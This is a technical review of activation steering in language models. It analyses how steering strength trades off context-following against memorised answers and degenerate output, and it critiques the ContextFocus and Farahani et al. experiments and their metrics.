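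Real models predict from more than the previous token. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) describes repetition as self-reinforcing, and *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains how greedy decoding then keeps a model in the loop. Steering may therefore only have to start a loop, at a strength well below the one where the prompt stops affecting the output. The model that produced the truncated name "Brian Nic" was also still using the passage. The end token may have behaved like the filler token in the example, its score rising faster than that of the name's next token until it was higher.

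### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on models ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered toward twelve concepts, including traits such as joy and evil and topics such as mathematics and medicine. They did not test steering a model's choice between memory and context.

To look for the bump, they tracked the eight tokens with the highest probability at a strength of 200. Most of their probabilities rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. When they steered toward joy, the leading tokens included "happiness" and "ecstatic". This selection favours tokens that are probable at extreme strengths, so the result is weaker evidence about the rest of the vocabulary. The tokens that came to dominate under steering at the final layer had the most extreme log-odds M, but at intermediate layers they usually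 did not. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the curves in real models better than it predicts which token will dominate.

The test of the tanh curve used 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, with Gemma 3 12B judging whether the concept was present. Most curves were S-shaped, but for some concepts and layers a hyphen or full stop acted as the filler token and became the most probable token over a range of strengths. The output then degenerated, and the share of responses showing the concept departed from the predicted curve.

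Another mismatch came from the judge. Steering Gemma 3 1B toward evil produced a curve that rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had accepted as evil, and a stricter instruction removed most of it. Under the original instruction, the judge accepted any related word, even in text that made no sense, so a high score on these curves doesn't show that the output was readable. Steering early layers gave more erratic curves, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.

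The theory's predictions about cross-entropy matched experiments best. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy in all models was U-shaped around zero strength and plateaued at large strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use both regimes in a two-step rule for choosing a strength.

### Steering as a change in prior odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering and prompting as two ways of changing a model's belief in a concept. In Bayes' rule, the odds of a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by a factor for the evidence. On a log scale the two add. Steering with strength m shifts the prior, and N examples in the prompt supply evidence:

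log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−κ)

Here b is the log prior odds without steering, a is the effect of one unit of strength, γ is the weight of the evidence, and κ makes each further example count for less. The probability of the behaviour is an S-shaped function of this sum and reaches one half when the sum is zero. With illustrative values of a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and κ = 0.5, the behaviour at strength m becomes more likely than not after (4 − m)² examples, which is 16 without steering, 4 at a strength of 2, and 36 at a strength of −2.

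To test this, they showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers that matched a persona, such as narcissism, and then asked a new question. They fitted the four constants to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. Predictions and measurements correlated at 0.98, as they did for a 70-billion-parameter model. This is strong evidence that, for these personas, the effects of steering and context add on the log-odds scale.

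The agreement held for moderate strengths, roughly −3 to 3 for three personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for two others. Beyond that, the share of answers matching the persona moved toward 50%, even after very long prompts. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the activations had left the region where their equation applies. The move toward 50% also fits the large-strength result. "Yes" was the matching answer for half of the statements, so a model that ignored the question and always answered "yes" would score 50%.

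In the three-token example, the Bayesian equation describes the contest between the memorised and context tokens alone. The log-odds of context over memory are −1 + 2α, which increase forever. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, add the missing breakdown by multiplying the steered part of the log-odds by a validity factor:

log-odds = (a·m + β) × D(m) + b

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

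D is close to 1 while activations stay near the region that the model learned to handle in training, and it decays smoothly as they move away. The constant m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is back in that region, while L and p set how fast D decays. At large strengths, the product m × D(m) behaves like m^(1−2p), so the preference for the target levels off if p is ½ and falls back if p is larger. The formula for utility, which is the model's ability to give a coherent and relevant answer at all, omits the a·m term and keeps only the decay.

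On two models, these curves explained more than 95% of the variance in most tests. The preference formula has nine adjustable constants when it covers both positive and negative strengths, so a close fit to a smooth curve is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance would be. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives some independent support for the geometry. It found that steering in a straight line between activations for different distributions of numbers produced predictions far from the intended ones, while following the curve of the natural activations produced closer ones.

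### Gains and losses at different rates

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, compare the benefit of steering on the target behaviour with its cost on unrelated questions. They score behaviour as B, the probability of desired answers minus that of undesired ones. For a strength r, they prove a lower limit on B:

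B(r) ≥ tanh(g·r + arctanh B₀)

B₀ is the score without steering, and g measures how well the push separates desired from undesired answers. If B₀ is −0.5 and g is 1, the score must be at least 0.42 at a strength of 1 and 0.90 at a strength of 2.

For unrelated questions, they assume that the push changes the logits of likely answers at random. Some wrong answers gain and others lose, so the effects cancel at first. But softmax uses exponentials, and raising one logit by x adds more than lowering another by x removes. The surplus grows with x², which gives an upper limit on the probability of a correct answer:

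P(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · k · (1 + s²r²/2))

P₀ is the probability without steering, s measures the size of the random changes, and k is a constant of at most 1. With P₀ = 0.9, s = 0.5 and k = 1, the limit is 0.89 at a strength of 1, 0.86 at 2 and 0.69 at 5. A moderate strength looks like a good choice because most of the benefit comes before the limit falls much.

The mathematics does not guarantee that moderate strengths improve behaviour with little loss of accuracy, because it only sets an upper limit on accuracy, and real accuracy could fall much faster. The evidence for moderate strengths comes from measurements with Llama 2 13B, where a strength of 2.5 turned the behaviour score from negative to positive with only a modest loss on multiple-choice exam questions. The curves had the predicted shapes, but the constants agreed less well. Fitting the behaviour curve gave values of g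 between 0.5 and 3, while direct estimates from the activations gave 0.1 to 0.4.

### Where the assumptions fail for memory and context

In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, a token's M is the same for every prompt. A vector that steers toward the context has to favour "Brian Niccol" after one passage and "Željko Komšić" after another, which a fixed set of shifts cannot do. A real model can do this because its later layers take the answer from the passage. That effect is part of R(α), which the simplified model leaves out. The three-token example is therefore valid for one prompt, but the context token's +1 can change with the prompt.

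This gap suggests why context steering must eventually fail. The part of the steered activation that depends on the passage is bounded, while the part that is the same for every prompt, αv, grows with α. At some strength, the tokens that v always favours should become more likely than the answer from the passage. No one has yet tested this explanation on knowledge conflicts.

Bigelow and colleagues consider only two competing concepts, a limitation they acknowledge, but a response to a conflict question can also contain neither answer. Their evidence term, N, counts examples of a behaviour, but a conflict prompt usually contains a single passage, and N does not measure how persuasive that passage is.

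The proof by Wolf and colleagues requires steering to raise every desired token more than every undesired one. Filler gains 2 per unit of strength while the context token gains 1, so the condition fails if filler counts as undesired. If filler counts as desired, the score can approach its maximum on meaningless text. Their formula for losses covers questions unrelated to the steering vector, not damage to the answer that the vector targets.

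### Whether there is a sharp threshold

All of these theories give smooth curves, so none predicts a strength at which usable text suddenly collapses. Bigelow and colleagues predict sudden shifts between two behaviours, but these are steep parts of an S-curve.

Greedy decoding can turn smooth changes in probability into abrupt changes in text. In the three-token example, the model starts its answer with the memorised token at strengths below 0.5, the context token between 0.5 and 4, and filler above 4. These limits differ from prompt to prompt. If the memorised token started with a logit of 10 instead of 2, the context token would need a strength above 4.5 to overtake it, but filler would already be ahead of both by then, so no strength would make the context token the most likely one.

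Averaging over many questions smooths out such jumps, but longer responses make them steeper because each token is another chance for a breakdown to start. If that chance is 1% per token, about 15% of 16-token answers fail. At 5%, about 56% fail. The share of degraded outputs can climb steeply between two neighbouring strengths even if the per-token probability has no threshold. The theories don't give the constants for a new model and vector, so finding where the climb occurs requires testing a range of strengths.

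## A strength sweep toward the context on Llama-3.1-8B

Anand and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B at five steering strengths, from 0 to 4. The share of outputs that contained the answer from the context nearly doubled between strengths 0 and 2, then fell. At a strength of 4, more than half of the outputs repeated the same text in a loop. Their method, ContextFocus, therefore uses a strength of 2.

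### How ContextFocus steers

The vector comes from 1,501 NQ-Swap questions. The model receives each question twice, once after an instruction to answer from a passage and the passage itself, and once alone. In one passage, Mirai Nagasu replaces the real actor, Rob Reiner, as Mike Stivic in the sitcom *All in the Family*. Anand and colleagues took the usual difference of means at the last token. They wrote the instruction in 20 ways and drew one at random for each question, so that the vector would depend less on any single wording.

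To choose a layer, they steered at each layer on 200 other NQ-Swap questions and kept layer 13, which had the highest p_s. They did this only at a strength of 2, which may give that strength a small advantage in the sweep, since a different layer might have been best at 1 or 3.

During generation, Anand and colleagues add the vector to every token after the prompt. As described, this can't change the first word of an answer, because the model predicts that word from the last token of the prompt. But the first word of the Starbucks answer did change under steering, from "Kevin" to "Brian". Steering may start slightly earlier, on the formatting tokens that open the model's turn, or random sampling may have caused the change. The paper does not report its decoding settings.

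The test prompt already tells the model to answer "according to the given context" and to keep to one sentence. In the unsteered results, the model is therefore often failing to follow an explicit instruction.

### Results at five strengths

| Strength | Context answer (p_s) | Memorised answer (p_o) | Neither | Memorisation ratio | Mean local loop rate | Flagged as looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
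| 0 | 36.1% | 30.4% | 33.5% | 45.7% | 0.0000 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 17.7% | 22.0% | 22.7% | 0.0001 | 0.0% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 7.5% | 21.7% | 9.6% | 0.0011 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 57.3% | 5.9% | 36.8% | 9.3% | 0.0178 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 5.0% | 70.7% | 17.1% | 0.2297 | 52.9% |

Anand and colleagues report every column except "Neither", which is 100% minus p_s and p_o. If some outputs count toward both answers, the true share with neither is higher than the value given.

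The first unit of strength raised the share of context answers by 24.2 points. About half of this gain came from memorised answers and half from outputs that had given neither answer. The second unit added 10.5 points, almost all from memorised answers. The third unit lowered the share of context answers by 13.5 points and the share of memorised answers by 1.6, so the share of outputs with neither rose by 15.1. If the sweep used 1,000 questions, as seems likely, the standard error of the 13.5-point drop is about 2 points, so the drop can't be due to chance.

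A strength of 2 was the best of five widely spaced settings, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 1 and 3. A parabola through the three middle values of p_s peaks at 1.94, which weakly suggests that a finer sweep would not have found a much better setting.

The loop rate grew roughly elevenfold as strength rose from 1 to 2, sixteenfold from 2 to 3 and thirteenfold from 3 to 4. Because these factors are similar, this looks more like steady exponential growth than a threshold between 2 and 3. Anand and colleagues describe the rate as low up to 2 and sharply higher at 3, but it was already rising below 3, where loops were still too rare to notice.

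The two loop columns also indicate how badly the flagged outputs looped. If unflagged outputs scored close to zero, the flagged ones averaged about 0.42 at a strength of 3 (0.0178 / 0.042) and 0.43 at a strength of 4. On that assumption, raising the strength from 3 to 4 made many more outputs loop but barely changed how badly the flagged ones looped on average. A slightly different threshold would probably flag a similar share of outputs, since most seem to score either well above 5% or close to zero.

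### Three questions at each strength

Anand and colleagues also show how the answers to the Starbucks, Oscars and Harry Potter questions changed with steering strength. Only the Harry Potter passage lacks the answer to its question.

| Strength | Who runs Starbucks? | Which film won Best Picture in 2024? | What role does the prophecy play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Kevin Johnson is the CEO of Starbucks, not Brian Niccol" | "I don't have information about the 2024 Oscars ceremony" | Four sentences of plot from memory |
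| 1 | "Brian Niccol" | A full sentence naming *Oppenheimer* | "The prophecy is not mentioned in the provided text" |
| 2 | "Brian Niccol" | The same sentence | "There is no prophecy in the provided text" |
| 3 | "Brian Nic" | "Oppenheimer won Best Picture at the 2024" | "There is a prophecy in the book", then the "mother's" loop |

All three answers were already good at a strength of 1. The evidence for choosing 2 over 1 therefore comes from the sweep, where the share of context answers was 10.5 percentage points higher at 2.

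In the Harry Potter output at a strength of 3, the model generated a claim that there was a prophecy and started to invent its content before the text began to loop. A filter that removed only the loop would leave a false statement about the passage.

Anand and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't indicate how common each failure is. Two of the three outputs at a strength of 3 stop early and the third loops. The sweep counted loops but not early endings.

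### Lost answers that did not loop

Looping cannot explain most of the drop in context answers between strengths 2 and 3. The share of context answers fell by 13.5 points, while the share of outputs flagged as looping rose by only 4.0. Even if every additional looping output had replaced a context answer, 9.5 points of the drop, or 70%, would have another cause.

Truncation is a likely cause, since an output such as "Brian Nic" counts toward the share with neither answer and toward no other measure in the table. Anand and colleagues list truncation and looping as typical results of excessive steering. Some outputs with neither answer may instead be loops of four or more tokens, which the local loop rate doesn't count. Others may be fluent sentences with a wrong name, or statements that the passage doesn't contain the answer.

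Even if some outputs counted toward both the context's answer and the memorised one, the share with neither rose by at least 7.6 points between strengths of 2 and 3. At a strength of 2, only 7.5% of outputs gave the memorised answer, so at most 7.5% could have given both, and at most 29.2% gave neither. At a strength of 3, at least 36.8% gave neither.

Between strengths of 3 and 4, by contrast, looping could account for the whole drop in context answers, which fell by another 33.0 points while flagged loops rose by 48.7. An operator who watched only for loops would see 4.2% of outputs fail at a strength of 3 and might accept that in exchange for stronger steering. Anand and colleagues write that stronger steering can help some inputs "at the cost of degradation in a small fraction of cases", and suggest adapting the strength to each input. In their sweep, the net loss of context answers at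 a strength of 3 was more than three times the flagged share.

### Why the memorisation ratio picks the wrong strength

The memorisation ratio was 9.6% at a strength of 2 and 9.3% at 3. Since lower is better, an operator who minimised it would choose 3, where the share of context answers is 13.5 points lower. The 0.3-point difference in the ratio is well within sampling error, so the ratio can't distinguish a good setting from a clearly worse one.

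The ratio is also lower, and therefore better, at a strength of 4 (17.1%) than at a strength of 1 (22.7%). At 4, the model gave the context answer in 24.3% of outputs and looped in more than half. At 1, it gave the context answer in 60.3% of outputs, with no flagged loops. The ratio counts only outputs that name one of the two answers, which were just 29.3% of all outputs at a strength of 4.

p_s is highest at a strength of 2, because it falls whenever an output loses the context answer, whatever the cause. Outputs that break off after the answer, such as the unfinished *Oppenheimer* sentence, still count toward p_s, so truncation needs a separate check.

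The same two answer counts allow a rough check of Bigelow and colleagues' equation, which predicts that the log-odds of the context answer over the memorised one rise in a straight line with strength. The log-odds were 0.17, 1.23, 2.25, 2.27 and 1.58 at the five strengths. They rose by 1.05 in the first step and 1.02 in the second, close to a straight line, but then levelled off and fell. If the line had continued to a strength of 3, the log-odds would have reached about 3.3, giving a memorisation ratio of 3.6%.

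The three-token example in the previous section doesn't reproduce this reversal, because its context token keeps gaining on the memorised one as steering strength increases. The validity factor proposed by Xu and colleagues allows the reversal, since the effect of steering can fade once activations leave the region that the model learned to handle. Alternatively, the breakdown may destroy context answers more often than memorised ones. Five points are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

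### Which questions the sweep used

According to the sweep's caption and one appendix, the test questions are 737 held-out questions from NQ-Swap, but another appendix describes them as 1,000 of ConFiQA's single-fact questions. The paper's revised version of 12 January 2026 still contains both descriptions.

The sweep was probably run on ConFiQA. In the main ConFiQA results, p_s is 35.3% without steering and 70.9% at a strength of 2, close to the sweep's 36.1% and 70.8%. The corresponding figures for NQ-Swap are 55.5% and 75.4%. Some of the sweep's percentages are also impossible with 737 questions. For example, the sweep reports 60.3%, but 444 correct answers would give 60.2% and 445 would give 60.4%.

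If so, Anand and colleagues chose the strength on the same benchmark they used for their main results. They do not say how many of the 1,000 questions are also among the 1,500 behind the main single-fact results, so those results may be slightly too favourable. This probably didn't affect the choice of strength, since a strength of 2 beat both neighbouring strengths by more than 10 points.

### A strength of 2 on other models and questions

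All the main experiments use a strength of 2. They cover Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, with 1,500 questions from each of ConFiQA's three subsets. The table gives the share of context answers for steering and for two alternatives.

| Model | Method | Single fact | Chain, one fact altered | Chain, all facts altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsteered | 35.3% | 30.2% | 12.5% |
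| | Steered | 70.9% | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| | Opinion prompt | 70.4% | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| | Opinion prompt and steering | 77.5% | 48.9% | 48.6% |
| | Fine-tuned | 58.4% | 57.5% | 46.3% |
| | Fine-tuned, with opinion prompt | 81.1% | 59.8% | 59.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Unsteered | 58.9% | 29.3% | 19.7% |
| | Steered | 67.8% | 40.5% | 35.1% |
| | Opinion prompt | 66.3% | 42.0% | 37.1% |
| | Opinion prompt and steering | 75.1% | 51.4% | 50.6% |
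| | Fine-tuned | 72.9% | 42.2% | 32.9% |
| | Fine-tuned, with opinion prompt | 77.4% | 57.3% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Unsteered | 47.3% | 37.1% | 28.8% |
| | Steered | 65.9% | 47.3% | 40.9% |
| | Opinion prompt | 64.0% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| | Opinion prompt and steering | 74.7% | 54.5% | 53.4% |

Steering increased the share of context answers in all nine comparisons with the unsteered model. The gain was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, the only model with a published sweep. On single-fact questions, its share rose by 35.6 points, compared with 18.7 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 8.9 for Mistral. Mistral had less room to improve, since it already gave the context answer to 58.9% of these questions without steering. The steering may also have been weaker in Mistral, because a strength of 2 multiplies a different vector in each model.

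For the other two models, Anand and colleagues selected layer 11 in Mistral-7B and layer 32 in Llama-3.1-70B, but they did not publish a strength sweep for either. They also did not report the lengths of their vectors or activations, so the relative strength is unknown for all three models. A strength of 2 could be too low for Mistral-7B or too high for Llama-3.1-70B.

At this strength, the average local loop rate stayed below 0.001 for every model and subset. The highest steered average was 0.0009, for Llama-3.1-8B on the questions with all facts altered. Three bad loops in 1,500 outputs would be enough to produce that average, so comparisons between such small numbers mean little.

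The loop rate also doesn't measure truncation, and the answer counts are only partly reassuring. On single-fact questions, the share of replies with neither answer fell from 32.4% to 19.9% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 16.4% to 19.7% for the 70-billion-parameter model. That rise could come from damaged answers or from fluent replies that matched neither answer string.

Steering reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average decoding time from 1.91 to 1.25 seconds because it halved the length of the answers. For Mistral, whose answers shortened only slightly, decoding time stayed at about 1.2 seconds.

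### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

The opinion prompt presents the passage as a statement by a person called Bob and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". On single-fact questions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of context answers to 70.4%, almost exactly the same share as with steering. For Mistral, the prompt and steering had similar effects on all three subsets. For Llama-3.1-70B, the prompt did better than steering on both kinds of chain question. Steering had a clear advantage only on Llama-3.1-8B's chain questions, where it led by 18 and 23 points.

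Combining the opinion prompt with steering worked better than either alone for Mistral and Llama-3.1-70B. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding the prompt to steering lowered the share of context answers on chain questions, from 54.5% to 48.9% in one case and from 53.3% to 48.6% in the other. The share with neither answer rose by 6.7 and 4.7 points. One possible reason is that the prompt and the vector push in the same direction, so a strength of 2 is too high when the two are combined. A sweep with the opinion prompt could test this, but Anand and colleagues used the standard prompt in theirs. Without that test, we can't assume that a strength chosen under one prompt will work under another.

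The fine-tuned models come from Context-DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer the context answer. Bi and colleagues introduced it along with ConFiQA. Steering beat Context-DPO on two of the three subsets for Llama-3.1-8B and on one for Mistral. With the opinion prompt, the fine-tuned models did best on all three subsets for both. But fine-tuning took 5.58 hours on 13,500 examples, while computing a steering vector from 1,500 examples took about 13 minutes.

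Anand and colleagues also tested COIECD, a decoding method that compares the model's predictions under different contexts before selecting each token. With Llama-3.1-8B on single-fact questions, it raised the share of context answers by only 0.2 points. It also took about four times as long as steering.

### The same strength with other vectors

The ContextFocus vector contrasts two things at once, the passage and the instruction. Anand and colleagues built a separate vector for each and compared them on NQ-Swap. The three vectors have an exact relationship:

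v(instruction and passage) = v(passage) + v(instruction)

The share of context answers was 55.5% without steering, 67.0% with the passage vector, 64.0% with the instruction vector and 75.4% with the combined vector. The separate gains of 11.5 and 8.5 points add up to almost exactly the combined gain of 19.9 points. A fourth vector, built from multiple-choice questions, reached 69.5%.

Anand and colleagues conclude that contrasting the passage and the instruction together is critical. But the combined vector is probably longer than either of its parts, so it pushes harder at the same strength. If the parts were equally long and at right angles, their sum would be 1.41 times as long, and using it at strength 2 would push as hard as using either part at strength 2.8. Without a strength sweep for each vector, some of the combined vector's advantage could come from its length rather than a better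 direction.

A similar problem appears in their test of how many examples a vector needs. They built vectors from sets of 1,500 to 13,500 ConFiQA examples. The smallest and largest sets gave nearly identical directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999, and the model gave the context's answer to about 55% of single-fact questions whatever the set size.

This is well below the 70.9% that the vector from NQ-Swap reached on the same kind of question, although the new vectors came from the benchmark's own training examples. Anand and colleagues do not explain the gap. With the ConFiQA vectors, 17.6% of outputs gave the memorised answer, almost the same as the 17.7% at a strength of 1 in the sweep. So these vectors may be shorter and have less effect at the same nominal strength.

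### A second team's results

Lou and colleagues ran ContextFocus as a baseline for their own method and found smaller gains. On NQ-Swap, it raised the share of context answers for Llama-3.1-8B from 49.4% to 56.8%, a gain of 7.4 points, while Anand and colleagues reported a gain of 19.9 points on the same dataset. The share rose from 45.8% to 51.2% for Mistral-7B, by 5.6 points for Qwen3-8B, and by 5.5 points for Gemma-2-9B.

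The two tests differ in several ways. Lou and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer from memory, which makes the memorised answer harder to displace. Their prompts contain the passage and the question but no instruction to follow the passage, and they don't count an output that also gives the memorised answer. They don't state the strength they used for ContextFocus. In the original sweep, a strength one unit too low or too high lowered the score by 10 to 14 points, so a poorly matched strength alone could explain most of the gap.

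Even so, ContextFocus slightly outperformed Lou and colleagues' own method for Llama-3.1-8B on this test, 56.8% to 55.5%. It also helped on RGB, a set of 100 questions, each with up to three retrieved passages that support a false answer. Llama-3.1-8B followed the passages on 69 of these questions with ContextFocus and 62 without it.

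## Sweeps in both directions between copying and recall

The ContextFocus sweep steered only toward the context. Farahani and colleagues steered in both directions with a single vector, at strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100 each way. They call it copying when a model gives the answer in the context and recall when it gives the one it memorised. A strength of −3 induced copying with little rise in perplexity. Inducing recall took a strength of +30, which raised perplexity sharply.

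### A vector for relevance

The vector comes from 7,642 pairs of sentences covering 27 relations, such as continent, employer and place of death. Each pair has a relevant and an irrelevant sentence that contain the same false answer. For example, Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, but the relevant sentence places it in the Americas, and the irrelevant one describes the Americas as a popular source of heirloom seeds. GPT-5-mini wrote both kinds of sentence at 12 to 16 words so that length would not distinguish them.

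The steering vector is the irrelevant mean minus the relevant mean. Adding it should make the model treat a passage as irrelevant, so a positive strength pushes the model toward recall. The vector may also encode a difference in topic, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to write the irrelevant sentences about everyday topics such as cooking or gardening, without naming the subject of the question.

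Farahani and colleagues steered at the subject of the fact (Elkhorn Ridge), the false answer in the passage (which they call the object), and the last token of the prompt. They expected the object to matter most because of an earlier study, *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory*, in which Farahani and Johansson (2024) tested ATLAS, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents. When asked for the capital of Sweden, ATLAS answered "Milan" after the sentence "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634", but "Stockholm" when the sentence left out "in Sweden". Farahani and Johansson swapped activations between runs at one group of tokens at a time. The object tokens had the most influence on what ATLAS copied, while the subject and the words for the relation helped determine whether it copied.

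### Test passages and models

The test questions come from PopQA and EntityQuestions, two collections of short factual questions about people, places and works. To test recall, Farahani and colleagues used passages that state a false answer with authority, such as "According to records" followed by a false birthplace. Unsteered models almost never gave the true answer after reading these passages. To test copying, the researchers used vague sentences such as "Official logs include the Turkey entry", which models usually ignored. They kept only questions for which a model could produce both the true and the false answer.

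The tested models were Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B, which have 1 to 2 billion parameters. T5Gemma reads the prompt with one network and writes the answer with another, while the other two use a single network for both. Decoding was greedy, so random sampling can't explain any change in the answers.

Each passage is a single sentence made from a template. The experiments don't cover retrieved documents that mention the false answer several times, surround it with supporting detail or mix it with true statements.

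### Peak success rates

The table gives the share of outputs that exactly matched the intended answer at the best layer for each model.

| Model | Test set | Order of the prompt | Recall at +30 | Copying at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | PopQA | Question first | 66% | 34% |
| | EntityQuestions | Question first | 53% | 38% |
| | PopQA | Passage first | 54% | 3% |
| T5Gemma-2B | PopQA | Question first | 74% | 46% |
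| | EntityQuestions | Question first | 74% | 39% |
| | PopQA | Passage first | 70% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-1B | PopQA | Question first | 25% | 15% |
| | EntityQuestions | Question first | 36% | 17% |
| | PopQA | Passage first | 52% | 8% |

These values accompany the paper's plots, and some differ from those in its running text. The text gives 42% instead of 53% for Gemma's recall on EntityQuestions. For T5Gemma on PopQA, it gives 54% instead of 46% for copying and 73% instead of 74% for recall. The text also seems to present the copying rates as rates of unsteered recall. With either set of numbers, recall at +30 succeeded more often than copying at −3 in every row.

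Copying is "easier to induce", as the paper's subtitle puts it, only in that it requires less steering strength and raises perplexity less. A model steered toward copying failed to copy in more than half of the cases, even at its best layer.

The order of the passage and question also affected copying. In Gemma, copying peaked at 34% when the question came first and 3% when the passage came first, possibly because Gemma processes text from left to right. If the passage comes first, the activation at the object token can't reflect the later question, so a vector for relevance may have little to act on. But recall steering at the same token still worked, so this can't be the whole explanation.

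OLMo responded far less than the other two models when the question came first, but when the passage came first, its recall reached 52%, almost the same as Gemma's 54%. Farahani and colleagues suggest that this kind of control may emerge with scale, but the passage-first result counts against that. OLMo also comes from a different family with different training, so results from this one small model can't isolate the effect of size.

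### Why recall took a larger push

Farahani and colleagues describe steering toward copying as reactivation and steering toward recall as suppression. The vector can induce copying just by strengthening a process that the model already uses whenever a passage looks relevant. To restore recall, it has to suppress that process while leaving the weaker signal from memory intact.

The test prompts may explain some of the asymmetry. The system prompt instructs the model to copy the exact answer from the context if it appears there, and to use its own knowledge only if the answer is "absent or unclear". Steering toward recall therefore has to overcome a direct instruction as well as an authoritative passage. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may affect the boundary between copying and recall.

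In the additive equation of Bigelow and colleagues, the strength that makes two answers equally likely is the starting log-odds divided by the effect of one unit of strength. Suppose one unit shifts the log-odds by 0.2. If an authoritative passage starts the model at 5 in favour of copying, steering towards recall makes the two equally likely at a strength of 25. If a vague sentence starts it at 0.5 in favour of recall, steering towards copying does so at only 2.5. The starting points alone could therefore make a tenfold difference to the strength needed.

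The size of the difference is also uncertain, because the sweep has no setting between 3 and 30. If the threshold is between 1 and 3 for copying and between 3 and 30 for recall, recall could need anywhere from barely more strength than copying to thirty times as much. The best layers also differed (for Gemma on PopQA, layer 6 for recall and layer 12 for copying), and the same nominal strength can be a different relative strength at each layer.

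The perplexity comparison has a similar problem. Perplexity rises slightly at a strength of −3 and sharply at +30, but steering ten times as strongly would probably reduce fluency more in either direction. A fairer comparison would use equal strengths, or strengths that change the same share of answers.

Results with another vector suggest that the asymmetry is not universal. Shih and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with a vector for how authoritative a claim sounds. Adding it at a strength of 4 raised the share of answers that followed the context from 14% to 76%, and subtracting it at a strength of 3 lowered the share from 90% to 6%. The push toward memory therefore needed slightly less strength. They scored only a choice among twelve colours, so the test could not show whether steering damaged the text. Asymmetries do occur in other kinds of steering. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026)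 found that more settings worked without degeneration when steering toward English than away from it.

### Why the object token matters

Farahani and colleagues could induce copying by steering the object, the subject or the last token, but they could restore recall only by steering the object. At the other two positions, a positive strength reduced copying without bringing back the true answer. A drop in copying is therefore not evidence that a model has returned to recall.

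To find out why, they traced three quantities through the layers, using questions whose subject and answers are single tokens:

- **Attention:** the highest attention that any head gives to the false answer in the passage, and to the subject in the question. Heads are the parts of an attention layer that look up information in parallel.
- **MLP output:** how much the small network in each layer, also called the MLP, favours the true answer and the false one.
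- **Answer probability:** how likely each answer would be if the model stopped at that layer and converted the last token's activation into a prediction.

Steering the object in Gemma toward recall immediately changed attention to the false answer in the steered layer, then reduced it in later layers. Attention to the subject rose. The MLP layers then favoured the true answer slightly more, though the effect was statistically weak. Finally, the true answer became more probable than the false one. Steering the subject or the last token changed attention much less and did not make the true answer more probable than the false one.

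Farahani and colleagues call this "jamming". Later tokens can use the passage only through attention, which compares their query vectors with a key vector computed from each earlier token's activation. Editing the object changes its key, which can stop all later tokens from retrieving the false answer, whereas editing the last token leaves the false answer as easy to retrieve as before. They add that the model has already accepted the passage by the last token, so an edit there comes too late.

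That explanation doesn't hold for every vector and model. Lou and colleagues restored most memorised answers on one test set by steering only the last token, though they used larger models, a different vector and no instruction to copy. The evidence for the object-only result is clearest for Gemma. According to the captions to the recall traces for T5Gemma and OLMo, steering worked from every position, but these captions repeat the wording of the copying captions, so this may be an editing error.

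Another weakness of the attention trace is that attention to an answer doesn't always promote it. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) increased the last token's attention to the false answer in two heads of GPT-2 and three heads of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The true answer then won in 50% of cases, a large increase, so these heads apparently suppress copying. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found that the same heads also suppress the true answer when the prompt contains that instead. A trace of the highest attention from any head can't distinguish heads that copy from heads that suppress copying, so it supports the jamming account but doesn't establish it.

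Steering the object also limits where an operator could use the method, because it requires identifying which tokens in the passage are the false answer. An operator who had identified those tokens could delete them instead.

### High F1 scores on collapsed text

At a strength of 100 in either direction, the text degenerated and perplexity rose sharply, but F1 often stayed high. In these experiments, Farahani and colleagues steered only the prompt tokens, so the damage had to reach the answer through attention.

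F1 combines precision, the share of output words that belong to the expected answer, with recall in a different sense from the one above, the share of expected words that appear in the output:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer is "Antarctica" and the output is "Antarctica" plus one nonsense word. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. With nine nonsense words, F1 falls to 0.18. A high score therefore rules out long stretches of nonsense in most outputs, but they may still contain a little. Many scoring programs also ignore punctuation, so they would give a perfect 1 to "Antarctica" followed by a string of hyphens.

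Perplexity changes much more, especially in short answers. If "Antarctica" takes two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 each, its perplexity is 1.1. Adding a third token with a probability of 0.00001 raises the perplexity to about 50. If the extra token is a hyphen that the scorer ignores, F1 doesn't change.

Averages can also hide how damage is spread across outputs. If 95 outputs have a perplexity of 2 and five have a perplexity of 10,000, the mean is about 502, but those five failures can lower mean F1 by at most 0.05. We can't tell from these two averages whether many outputs contain stray tokens, a few are severely damaged, or both.

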